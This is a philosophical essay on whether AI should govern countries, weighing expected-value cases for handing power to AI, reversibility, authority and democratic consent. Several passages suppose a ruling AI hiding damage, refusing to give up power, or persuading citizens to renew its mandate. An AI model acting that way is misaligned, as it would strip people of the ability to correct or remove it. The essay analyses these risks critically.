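According to the parity objection, the four difficulties count equally against human and AI rulers, so they can't be a reason to prefer human ones. If a parliament refuses to hand a task to AI because nobody can measure success at it, a defender of AI rule can reply that nobody can measure parliament's success either. Ministers also choose between contested values, wait decades to see the results of pension reforms, and have no ground truth to settle whether a tax is fair. They shape voters' preferences through schools and campaigns, and voters then judge them by those preferences.

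In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan defends a similar principle for epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. He is answering Estlund, who accepts that education improves political judgment but thinks a citizen could reasonably suspect that educated people have other traits, such as indifference to the poor, that cancel the benefit. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification nobody can reasonably reject, so he thinks this suspicion is enough to rule out giving educated people extra votes. Mulligan replies that a citizen could just as reasonably suspect the whole electorate of damaging traits. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to epistocracy fails if it would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government.

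The constraint is a good answer to the claim that AI rule must be illegitimate because its results are hard to measure, but not to the claim that nobody has yet shown that AI governs better. It also applies only to objections that would rule out every system, and a difficulty can be worse for one system than for another.

### Two schools without exam results

Suppose two schools never publish their exam results. A parent with a daughter at one of them can't tell which is better, so she has no duty to move her daughter to the other.

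According to the parity objection, human governments also lack evidence that they govern well. If so, the lack of evidence for AI government doesn't show that people govern better. But a duty to let AI govern requires evidence that AI would govern better, and the lack of evidence for human government doesn't provide it.

The difficulties aren't exactly equal, however. Slow feedback is less of a problem for a form of government that has existed for a long time. For example, the effects of pension reforms from the 1950s have now appeared, though people still argue about them. The record of human government also includes world wars and genocide, so it isn't a strong argument for human rule, but it has taught people what to guard against. AI rule has no such record. Preference shaping may also be worse under AI, since AI has already out-persuaded elite debaters.

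Rost adds that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A journalist can learn enough economics to catch a finance minister's mistake, but nobody could learn enough to catch a superintelligent AI's. Rost assesses such an AI against six requirements for legitimate institutions and finds serious failures on four. He thinks better design could fix two of these, by limiting the AI's mandate and making institutions more resilient. He thinks the other two, giving citizens reasons they can follow and protecting them from domination, need new political theory.

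A defender of AI rule can point out that existing institutions don't fully meet the six requirements either, as Rost acknowledges. He argues that they come much closer, because their staff are only somewhat more expert than the people who oversee them. This gives human government an advantage on whether people can control their rulers, but it doesn't settle which rulers make better decisions.

### Who has to prove what?

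The burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone who says that people have a duty to let AI govern has to show, among other things, that AI governs better. The claim that letting AI govern would be wrong needs its own argument. Someone who says only that a country may keep its elections for now has much less to prove.

Liberals often presume that people should live as they see fit, so those who want to coerce them must justify doing so. Mulligan places this burden on supporters of the coercive state. It applies to a human tax collector as much as to an AI one, so it does not favor the present system over government by AI.

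People tend to protect the present system anyway. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

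Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. They would ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she should explain why the present amount is best. They apply the test to human intelligence. Few people who oppose raising it would want to lower it, yet it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were ideal.

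The same test works for some uses of AI in government. As *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* points out, people and machines have long run many public programmes together. An official who opposes both more and less automation in a benefits office should be able to say why the current amount is right. She might cite the cost of retraining staff, or a risk of large errors that outweighs the likely savings. Bostrom and Ord accept both kinds of reason in principle. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke 2020) argues that they need to clarify what burden their test imposes.

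The reversal test is much weaker against people who oppose giving AI any power to rule. No AI has the final say over a country's laws, so AI's share of that power can't be reduced. Believing that the best share is zero isn't a sign of bias either, since astrologers, for example, should have no share in public decisions. Bostrom and Ord themselves say that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes.

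Another way to check for bias is to imagine that an AI has governed a country tolerably for a century, and a reformer proposes replacing it with an elected parliament, which nobody has tried. Someone who would advise caution here as well is cautious about untested government in general. But if they would favour elections at once, whatever the results, they must think that people have a right to rule themselves, which may be correct but isn't an argument about who governs better.

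### When the stakes are enormous

A defender of AI rule may say that waiting for strong evidence is a mistake. People leave a house that might be on fire before they have proof, because staying could kill them and leaving is only a minor inconvenience. Similarly, if AI rule could produce vast benefits, modest evidence might be enough to justify it.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which AI pursues a compromise between moral theories would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best future, and that a future without such guidance would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, continuing without handoff would achieve less than 1 per cent of the best future's value. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. He reckons that handoff could greatly benefit billions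 of beings for each person who loses a vote, and compares this to disenfranchising one person to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

Suppose a successful handoff is worth 100, human rule is worth 1, and a failed handoff is worth nothing. Handing off then has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. That would be a very low standard of evidence for giving up self-government.

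But a failed handoff could be much worse than nothing. Bentham's Bulldog fears that people might inflict suffering on digital minds across galaxies, and an AI with the wrong values could do the same. If failure is worth −100, the chance of success has to be above 50.5 per cent to justify a handoff, and this rises to 91 per cent if failure is worth −1,000. Large stakes therefore justify acting on weak evidence only if the possible losses are much smaller than the possible gains.

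Bentham's Bulldog doesn't use the stakes to excuse weak evidence of safety unless the alternative is worse. His estimates also depend on his values. Someone who sees no moral reason to create extra happy people will give little weight to most of those digital minds, so she may see a much smaller gain in the same future.

High stakes can also be a reason to wait. If space will still be there in 50 years, waiting sacrifices a small part of the possible gain and gives people time to learn whether the AI is safe. Bentham's Bulldog himself says that within 500 years we'll either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. Waiting is harder to defend in an emergency. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of an arms race close to becoming a world war, in which leaders might reasonably trust an AI they wouldn't otherwise trust.

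### An expected-value example

Smaller numbers make it easier to see what the decision depends on. Let continuing with human rule be worth 0. Suppose ceding rule has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 for good. Its expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

People should then keep power, even though handoff would probably go well. If they could take power back in time to limit the loss to 10, the result would be

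0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8

All these numbers are invented, and fairly small changes to them can reverse the answer.

| Assumptions | Chance of success | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | 90% | 10 | 100 | −1 |
| Reversal limits the loss | 90% | 10 | 10 | +8 |
| Success is more likely | 95% | 10 | 100 | +4.5 |
| The gain is twice as large | 90% | 20 | 100 | +8 |
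| The loss is ten times as large | 90% | 10 | 1,000 | −91 |

In general, ceding rule has a positive expected value when the chance of success is above

loss ÷ (gain + loss)

This comes to 90.9 per cent for the permanent loss and 50 per cent for the limited one. With a permanent loss, raising the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent changes the answer from no to yes. Nobody could estimate the chance that precisely for something no country has ever done.

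Setting human rule at 0 also assumes that it carries no risk of disaster. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* thinks that a few hundred more years of human control over ever more powerful weapons would probably end in catastrophe. Even a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 26 per cent over 300 years. If human rule has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 and no chance of a gain, it is worth −5, and ceding rule at −1 is the better choice. The parity objection is most useful here, because it requires counting the possible disasters of human rule as well as the AI's. The right comparison might still be human rule with AI advisers, who could lower the 5 per cent risk without taking power.

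People may also be unable to reverse the handoff when they need to. Let r be the chance that they regain power after a handoff has gone wrong, in which case they lose 10 instead of 100. The expected value is −1 + 9r, which is positive whenever r is above one in nine. Successful drills with a well-behaved AI would provide little evidence about r, because an AI that has gone wrong may hide the damage or refuse to give up power.

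### Could people take power back?

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that a handoff to AI can't be undone by arguing that one could say the same of leaving power with humans. People have kept harmful institutions in place for centuries. It isn't obvious to him that human power which may later pass to AI is less risky than AI power which may later pass to humans. He wants a legal process for reversing an early handoff, much like a constitutional convention.

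Bentham's Bulldog is right that human rule can also become permanent, but while people hold power, they can still decide to give it to an AI. Once they have given it to a far more capable AI, they can get it back only if the AI co-operates or they can still force it to. He would hand over most decisions only once AI shows immense cognitive superiority, which is when force would be least likely to work. His legal process is therefore most credible for an early, limited handoff.

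His reply has a stronger version. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. Superintelligence would end that balance by default, even if it were aligned and a democracy built it, because whoever controlled it could defeat any opposition. If so, keeping humans in charge might leave only a few people in charge, and voters might find them as hard to remove as an AI.

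Handoff carries this danger too. A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter objects that anyone who secretly controlled a ruling AI would control every institution at once. The reader adds that the AI's virtue wouldn't prevent this, because a company could build a virtuous AI to win people's trust and then alter it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he supports handoff only to AIs that really are virtuous. That keeps his thesis consistent, but it requires the AI's guardians to protect it from tampering for as long as it rules.

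A country could make reversal easier by having the AI's powers lapse after five years unless citizens voted to renew them, so people wouldn't have to organise a removal. The country would also need to keep the police, the courts and the power supply under human control, and keep enough trained officials to take over. Even then, a very persuasive AI might convince citizens to renew its powers every time.

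Reversibility also has drawbacks. People might take power back from an AI that was governing well, which is presumably why Forethought's podcast discussion with him considers whether humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him up this way so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. If people wrongly ended one successful handoff in five and lost its whole gain, the +8 in the example would fall to +6.2, still far better than the −1 for an irreversible handoff. The drawback could be greater for a treaty. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that the United States and China might use AIs to guarantee an agreement because neither trusts the other's politicians to keep their word. The guarantee would be worth little if either country could switch it off.

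### Delegating one decision or all of them

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out mathematically when a person should let an AI decide for her. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what it can do.

If the AI shares her values, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" its beliefs. For any quantity X and any threshold t, this means

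E[X, given that the AI expects at least t] ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. For example, if she learns that the AI expects a policy to save at least 500 lives, she must come to expect at least 500 too. If the AI may have different values, she must also come to share its preferences between options once she learns what it believes and wants. That amounts to nearly perfect alignment.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. People use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fees. Suppose an AI shares a country's values except that it gives military security twice the weight that citizens do. The difference would hardly ever affect how it timed traffic lights, but it could decide whether the country went to war.

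The requirement for delegating everything is stricter than a defender of AI rule needs. It is not met if the person would rather make even one possible decision herself, whereas a country might accept some worse decisions in return for better ones overall. Herrmann and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the decisions that are likely to arise. But they point out that a more capable AI will face different decisions from those people face now, because it has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. A good record on today's decisions may therefore be a poor guide to the average over the decisions the AI would face.

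### Five decisions on a scale

Public decisions vary widely in how much evidence people could get about them. The table rates five decisions on the conditions that let people measure whether an AI is better at driving or diagnosis. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Decision | Agreed outcome | Many similar cases | Prompt results | Human baseline | AI can't alter its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
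| Traffic signals | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organ allocation | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Interest rates | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Epidemic closures | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Constitutional change | No | No | No | No | No |

Traffic signals come close to meeting every condition. A city could let an AI control the signals at half its junctions, chosen at random, and compare delays within weeks, though comparing crashes would take longer. Drivers and pedestrians might still disagree about how long people should wait to cross the road.

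Organ allocation also provides many cases, and hospitals record who survives. Researchers could compare an AI with the rules that doctors and officials use now. But a kidney might give one patient 15 more years and another, who has waited much longer, only five. An AI might predict those numbers better than any doctor, but that wouldn't settle who should get the kidney. Survival takes years to measure, and the AI might raise its survival rate by favouring patients who were likely to do well anyway.

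Elected politicians can set the goal for interest-rate policy, as in the central-bank model. But there are only a few rate decisions a year, and each takes many months to affect prices. Past decisions provide a human baseline, but nobody can rerun a recession with a different rate. An independent statistics office would make it hard for the AI to alter the figures used to judge it.

Closures during an epidemic raise disputes about liberty and about how much preventing a death is worth. Infections rise or fall within weeks, while the harm to children's education may take years to appear. Countries can compare their records, but their populations differ in age, housing and how far they obey the rules. An AI that controlled testing as well as closures could change the number of recorded infections without changing the number of sick people.

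Constitutional change meets none of the conditions. People disagree about its aims, each case is nearly unique, and the results may take generations to appear. The historical record of past amendments doesn't provide a usable success rate. An amendment can also change who votes, who sits on the courts and who counts as a citizen, and therefore who judges whether it worked.

Most of the differences in the table are of degree. People could learn more about interest rates, and even about epidemics, with more cases or a longer wait. The power to change who judges the results looks like a difference in kind, because more data can't make up for losing an independent judge. Epidemic powers would raise the same problem if they let an AI postpone elections.

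The difficulties apply most equally to humans and AI in constitutional change, the last row of the table. Human politicians don't meet the conditions there either, and neither side can show that it decides better. Constitutional mistakes are also the hardest to undo. A city can restore its old traffic signal timings in an afternoon, but a country that has given an AI the final say over its constitution may need the AI's consent to reverse that decision.

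## Would better results create a duty to obey?

Suppose everyone knew that a particular AI governed better than any human government. People would have a strong reason to listen to it, but they might still have no duty to obey it.

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) describes authority as the power to impose duties on other people at will. If a government with authority tells a woman to register her car, she has a duty to do it because the government said so, sometimes even if the government made a mistake. Someone who refrains from murder because murder is wrong isn't obeying in this sense, and neither is someone who pays a tax only to avoid a fine. An AI could therefore give instructions that everyone ought to follow without having any authority, if people already had a duty to do those things.

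### What drivers and doctors owe

If a driver has a duty to use a safer, self-driving car, she owes that duty to the people she might hit. It gives her a reason to let the car drive, but it gives the car no power over her. She still decides where to go and whether to travel at all. If the car told her to visit her mother, she might have good reason to go, but she would have no duty to obey.

A doctor's duty to use a more accurate AI depends on what the patient wants. A man who asks whether a mole is cancerous wants the right answer, so a doctor who ignores the better test serves him badly. But he can refuse the test, or refuse treatment even if the diagnosis is certain, whereas people can't refuse a law in the same way.

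Neither duty is a duty to submit to a ruler, but driving is closer to politics than diagnosis is. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, points out that voting affects other people. A majority that sets a speed limit imposes it on everyone who uses the road. A voter's claim that her life is her own business doesn't extend to her neighbours' lives. If careless voting endangers others as careless driving does, voters may have a duty to give up some of their power.

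They would owe that duty to their fellow citizens, but the duty wouldn't determine who should have the power instead. A drunk driver ought to hand over her keys, and a sober friend may then drive everyone home, but that doesn't give him the right to decide where the passengers live.

### Why knowing best doesn't make someone the boss

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, illustrate why competence doesn't entitle someone to power. Suppose you are a brilliant investor, and your friend spends impulsively and makes risky investments. You care about her and would manage her money better than she does, but this doesn't entitle you to take over her bank account. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

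The example is less decisive for politics, because your friend's money is mostly her own concern, while a country's laws concern everyone. Estlund therefore adds that nobody has authority over others, or may legitimately coerce them, without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. A qualified view can be mistaken, but not so unreasonable that its objections may be ignored.

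Suppose an AI's laws really are more just, but a thoughtful citizen suspects that its makers trained it to favour people like themselves. If her suspicion is qualified, the AI's superiority can't justify its rule, even though she is wrong. But if everyone knew that the AI governed better, nobody could reasonably hold this suspicion. Estlund's principle would then rule the AI out only if someone had another kind of qualified objection, for example that people have a right to govern themselves.

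In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that the principle doesn't exclude rule by the wise as firmly as Estlund wants. Estlund says little about which views are qualified, but he thinks a justification needn't satisfy Nazis. In a country where almost everyone was a Nazi and a few people knew better, the majority's objections wouldn't count, so the principle would allow the few to rule. Estlund could accept this, but he would then agree with epistocrats that some people's poor judgment can justify others in ruling them, and disagree only about how poor it has to be.

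Lippert-Rasmussen also asks whether a view qualifies by meeting a fixed standard or by comparing well with the other views in the country. With a fixed standard, everyone in a country might fail, and the principle wouldn't prevent the least unreasonable of them from ruling. With a comparative standard, one very good view could disqualify views that would otherwise be acceptable. This is especially awkward for opponents of AI rule, because the views of an AI far wiser than any person might disqualify every human view.

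A fixed standard seems closer to how people treat children. Estlund notes that adults may overrule a child because the child falls below some level of competence and would otherwise make serious mistakes. A competent adult doesn't lose the right to run her own life because someone else is more competent. By analogy, an AI could be far more competent than an electorate without being entitled to overrule it, provided the electorate was competent enough. But Estlund doesn't say how competent that is. He admits that defenders of democracy have to explain why the standard for voting should be high enough to exclude children but not much higher.

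He also raises a problem for his own principle. If an AI could make much more just laws, it isn't obvious why people should give up those laws to satisfy views that are reasonable but mistaken. He suggests that democracy probably needs to produce fairly good decisions as well as treat people equally. He also allows that rule by the wise might in principle be morally preferable.

Lippert-Rasmussen prefers a more modest argument against giving power to experts, which is that people may co-operate less with a ruler they didn't choose. Suppose an AI's plan for an epidemic would prevent 10,000 deaths if everyone followed it, and a parliament's plan would prevent 8,000. If 60 per cent of people follow the AI's plan and 90 per cent follow parliament's, and the benefits fall in proportion, the AI's plan prevents 6,000 deaths and parliament's prevents 7,200. This is a good reason to count obedience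 when predicting results, but it is not an objection to an AI that gets better results even after some people have disobeyed.

### Authority as a service

In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) lists several grounds that philosophers have offered for a duty to obey a government, including consent, fairness among people who benefit from the same rules, and the service a government provides. Better results matter most directly to the service ground, which Joseph Raz developed into a theory of authority.

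According to Raz's normal justification thesis, roughly, one person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons she already has by obeying the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgment. For example, a woman ought to pay her fair share towards hospitals and roads. She would probably get the amount wrong if she worked it out herself, so she does better by paying the amount a competent tax office sets. An AI that calculated fair shares more accurately would have a stronger claim to her obedience.

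Raz adds an independence condition, which limits the thesis to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Even if an AI could choose better husbands than women choose for themselves, no woman would have a duty to marry the man it picked. Among political decisions, how often to inspect bridges looks more like a tax calculation, while whether a small country should merge with its neighbour looks more like marriage. On Raz's view, an AI could have authority over bridge inspections but not over the merger, however good its judgment about both.

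Raz's theory doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, but Rost points out that they must be able to assess its record. The supposition that everyone knows the AI governs better meets this requirement, but in practice it could be very hard to meet.

Viehoff accepts that experts can have authority because they provide a service. Suppose a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who can't reach him tells another passenger how to revive him. She should do what the doctor says because she has a duty to try to save the man, and following the doctor's instructions is the best way to do it. The doctor needs medical knowledge but no special insight into whether she ought to help.

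Governments ask for more, since a state tells parents to send their children to school whether or not they want to give them a decent start in life. Viehoff concludes that a ruler whose authority rests on expertise needs moral expertise, because it has to weigh every consideration and reach a final answer. He sets aside narrower cases, such as a chief scientist who decides how to limit an infectious disease after citizens have democratically accepted a duty to limit it. An AI could also have this narrower kind of authority, which would resemble letting people choose the goals and AI choose the means.

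### Can people tell whom to obey?

For Viehoff, an expert can have political authority over a country only if two further conditions hold. People must be able to identify the expert reliably, or they can't benefit from her judgment. Most of them must also identify the same expert, because a country can't have several systems of property law at once.

The first condition depends on how much harm a wrong choice does. Suppose a woman is right about 70 per cent of moral questions, the best AI is right about 90 per cent, and its rivals are right about 50 per cent. If q is her chance of picking the best AI, following her choice makes her right with probability

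0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)

This is above 70 per cent if q is above one half. If the rivals are manipulative and right only 10 per cent of the time, q has to be above three quarters. Viehoff says that people must be better at identifying the expert than at judging the questions themselves. That seems too strict in the first example, because the rivals are also often right, but it is roughly accurate in the second.

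Viehoff thinks moral experts are especially hard to identify, because people can judge an expert's moral record only by their own moral views. People who disagree about morality will therefore choose different experts, even if each chooses sensibly.

An experiment by Engel and his colleagues shows how this could happen with AI. They gave four language models three moral dilemmas. All four models favoured diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and did so more often than human participants. In the other two dilemmas, saving five people meant pushing a man off a bridge or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise survive. Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models usually chose to. A citizen who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five would probably trust Claude, while her neighbour who thinks it right would trust one of the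 others. Each might benefit from obeying an AI, but they would obey different ones.

Children avoid this problem because they obey their parents without first checking that their parents are wise. Adults could likewise agree to obey whichever AI held a certain title, and they would then all follow the same AI. But Viehoff thinks such a policy would very probably not be worth adopting, because people would have no good way to tell whether the AI deserved its title.

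Viehoff's reply is strong against any AI that people are likely to meet, but it doesn't show that superior judgment could never create a duty to obey. If everyone knew which AI was best, both of his conditions would hold. That knowledge is much harder to get than it sounds, because an AI could be the best judge in a divided country without most citizens being able to tell.

### Obeying the office

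Viehoff distinguishes between a duty to obey someone because she is an expert and a reason to choose experts for jobs that already carry authority. A country needs common rules about property and traffic, so people have reason to obey whoever holds the office that sets them. If a less able candidate wins the office, the authority belongs to her rather than to the better candidate who lost.

An AI could be given the job of setting limits on water use during a drought. If most people kept to the limits, someone who watered her lawn every night would be taking unfair advantage of her neighbours. She would have a duty to keep to the limits, just as she would if a human council had set them. The AI's skill would be a reason to give it the job, but people's duty to obey would come mainly from their need for a common rule.

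### Brennan's right to competent government

Jason Brennan's competence principle is the strongest argument that better results can create a duty. Under this principle, a government is presumed to wrong people if it takes their lives, liberty or property, or seriously harms their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man because they disliked his face, he would have a right to a new trial, and their wish to take part wouldn't outweigh that right. Brennan concludes that a country should presumptively replace an incompetent way of making political decisions with a competent one.

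The principle is a problem for defenders of democracy. A voter who asks what entitles an AI to rule her must also explain what entitles her to help rule everyone else if she does it badly. If her country keeps starting foolish wars, the people who die in them have a serious complaint, even though every voter had an equal say.

A defendant has a right to a competent jury, not to the best jury in the country. Likewise, a competent parliament doesn't automatically become incompetent because an AI governs better. A defender of AI rule can answer that standards of competence rise. A surgeon who operated with unwashed hands in 1830 met the standards of his day, but a surgeon who did so now would be negligent. Sparrow and Howard similarly think that once cars drive themselves more safely than people do, a sober human driver will be like a drunk one.

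This answer is convincing where people agree on what counts as a mistake. If an AI could reliably foresee famines, a government that refused to use it and let people starve would be incompetent by any reasonable standard. The answer is less convincing where a parliament understands the facts but gives liberty or equality more weight than the AI does.

Brennan's principle also requires political decisions to be competent, which leaves room for other requirements. Suppose a foreign army invades a badly run country and governs it competently. People may be better off, but few of us would think this alone gave them a duty to obey the invaders. The principle can therefore give officials and voters a duty to replace bad government without giving every citizen a duty to obey whatever replaces it.

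### Does an AI ruler have to explain itself?

Some objections apply to AI rulers in particular. The philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by algorithms is illegitimate because people can't see how the algorithms reach their decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that this is too simple, and that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations to the public.

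The paper is persuasive that opacity matters because of what it does to people. If a government stops a woman's housing benefit and nobody can say why, she can't challenge the decision, which she has a right to do. An election is opaque too, since nobody knows exactly why millions of people voted as they did, but the losing candidate has no right to their reasons.

The paper goes on to argue that AI decision-makers don't seem to be bound by these obligations as human officials are, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. That may be true of the AI itself, just as a calculator has no duty to explain its answers. But the people who installed the AI and the officials who stopped the woman's money still owe her a way to appeal. If no human official remained, she would have nobody to hold to that obligation, which seems to make her position worse. The paper doesn't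 conclude that rule by AI is legitimate, and it says that philosophers need to look for new grounds for considering such rule illegitimate.

A transparent AI that gave reasons and heard appeals would answer most of this objection. Rost describes a further requirement from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that laws should come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. An AI could explain a law clearly and still fail this requirement, because citizens would have had no part in making the law.

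### Is a superior machine a social superior?

Lechterman doubts that social equality counts against an AI ruler, because the AI wouldn't live among the people it ruled. Citizens under a single AI would also be equal to each other in one sense, since none would have power over the law.

Estlund's account of equality suggests that better results still wouldn't be enough to create a duty to obey. He thinks people may have a right against what he calls asymmetrical subjection, in which some have legal power over others who have no such power over them. His example is officials who vote on a colony's laws but aren't subject to them. An AI ruler would be in a similar position, since it could raise people's taxes without paying any.

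Whether this matters depends partly on what the AI is. People don't feel inferior to a thermostat, even if it controls the temperature of a whole building, but advocates of AI rule usually have something much more sophisticated in mind. Bentham's Bulldog wants rulers with compassion and a real interest in moral truth, and he expects future digital minds to deserve political rights. An AI like that would be enough like a person to raise the question of equality again, and the qualities that would make it fit to rule also make it harder to say that it isn't anyone's superior.

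Citizens would also be unequal to each other if some of them, such as the AI's engineers, could secretly change its values. The AI's benevolence would not prevent this, but full transparency could help expose it.

Other arrangements avoid more of the problem. Lechterman describes a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo to give every citizen a personal bot, which would learn her views and negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. Citizens would then have equal power, whereas under a single AI ruler they would have none. Lechterman worries that the proposal could still produce poor laws and favour people with more time or education.

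If the AI is transparent and benevolent, the objection from equality still has some force, but it has to be weighed against the AI's better results. Estlund himself asks how much justice people should give up to avoid a hierarchy, but doesn't answer.

### Deciding for themselves

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru whose policies are excellent and closely match what people want. Politicians start to copy its proposals, and eventually a referendum lets its decisions take effect automatically. Slater thinks the public has lost something, even though the laws are good, because it no longer authorises them.

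Slater compares this to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking her employer. The employer can reasonably feel wronged even if he would have ordered the same desks. If he had told her in advance to decide such things herself, she wouldn't have wronged him, but the decision still wouldn't have been fully his. Slater connects this to autonomy, the value of shaping one's own life. He thinks a society has autonomy too, and that it needs to approve important decisions regularly and know enough about them to be responsible for the results.

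Estlund doubts this move from a person to a society. He argues that even if a country governs itself, its individual members are subject to other people. A woman whose side loses an election gets laws she voted against, and it is hard to see how that makes her the author of her own life. The objection is therefore weaker for each citizen than the furniture example suggests. Unlike Landru's subjects, though, she had a vote and can try to win the next election.

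Slater would accept laws drafted by an AI if it could explain them and the public had a say on whether to adopt them. At least some people would need to understand the explanation well enough to pass it on to the rest. This answers the objection by leaving the final say with the public, so transparency and benevolence alone wouldn't be enough.

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* makes the related objection that people need the chance to achieve something morally important together as a people. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, after hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions against it. If an AI had ended the trade in 1700, the British public would not have had that achievement.

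Ending the slave trade in 1700 would have been right because it would have spared millions of people from being shipped across the Atlantic. Nobody should have to stay enslaved so that others can have the achievement of freeing them. The objection that AI government would deprive people of such achievements is more plausible once an AI has dealt with the gravest injustices, or where delay mainly harms the people deciding. It doesn't depend on any defect in the AI, so it would apply even to a perfectly open and kind one. But the loss would be smaller because people might still achieve a good deal together outside government, for example by caring for refugees or restoring a forest.

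### Would it help if people approved?

People may care less about taking part in decisions than philosophers do. In another experiment that Engel describes, participants earned money through a tedious task and paid a 30 per cent tax, which went to charity. They could pay to replace a random choice among ten charities with a vote. The more influence a vote gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most participants also expected to approve of the charities the others would choose, and the researchers concluded that people wanted influence mainly as a way to get the money where they wanted it, rather than for the sake of taking part.

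In IE University's 2021 survey, many people supported replacing some politicians with AI. The survey came before ChatGPT, so few respondents would have had much experience talking to a capable AI.

Stone and Mittelstadt explain why even overwhelming support wouldn't make AI rule legitimate. Social scientists often call a government legitimate if people believe it has a right to rule. Philosophers usually ask whether it actually has that right, and people can be wrong about that. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because they seem objective and people stop questioning them once they use them every day.

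If approval were enough, an AI that 51 per cent of people supported would lose its right to rule if support fell to 49 per cent. A government that could change people's opinions could also give itself that right. Polls are still useful, because a government that few people accept will have trouble governing. Engel's experiment shows what a group of participants wanted from a vote, so by the same reasoning it can't show that taking part has no value beyond its results.

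### Could a vote hand over power for good?

Perhaps people could consent to AI rule, not just approve of it. Stone and Mittelstadt say consent must be informed and voluntary, and that it is voluntary only if people have a reasonable alternative. A patient can go to another doctor, but a citizen who doesn't want an AI government would have to leave the country, which many people can't afford to do.

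A referendum doesn't solve this, because people who vote against the AI haven't consented, and they could be nearly half of the voters. Human governments don't have everyone's consent either, but an election can still authorise them. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about this kind of authorisation, which relies on each citizen having equal influence over a common decision. A fair and well-informed referendum would also give citizens that influence, so it could authorise an AI, at least at first.

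The difficulty is how long the authorisation lasts. Slater considers a vote on Landru every 50 years. He declines to say exactly how often would be enough, but insists that authorisation can't be a single event. With a 50-year gap, someone who turned 18 a year after one vote would be 67 before she could take part in the next. If there were never another vote, the AI would eventually rule a country where nobody alive had approved it.

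Existing constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, as the 1787 Constitution binds Americans today. But the living can amend a constitution, which is much of what makes it reasonable to hold them to it. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, goes further by tracing every official's power back through parliament to the voters, and each election renews that link. A single referendum on AI rule would link the ruler only to the people who voted in it, and their grandchildren would never have had equal influence over how they were governed.

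A majority can therefore authorise an AI to govern while voters keep a real power to replace it. It can't use its equal say to take that say away from later generations, because the vote got its authority from equal influence. If a country did this anyway, later generations still wouldn't be free to ignore every law. Stone and Mittelstadt note that South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate but still justified in enforcing the law against murder. People under a permanent AI ruler would likewise have a duty not to kill, and often good reasons to follow sensible rules about traffic or water. But they would owe such duties to each other, and a vote held before they were born wouldn't create a duty to obey the AI.
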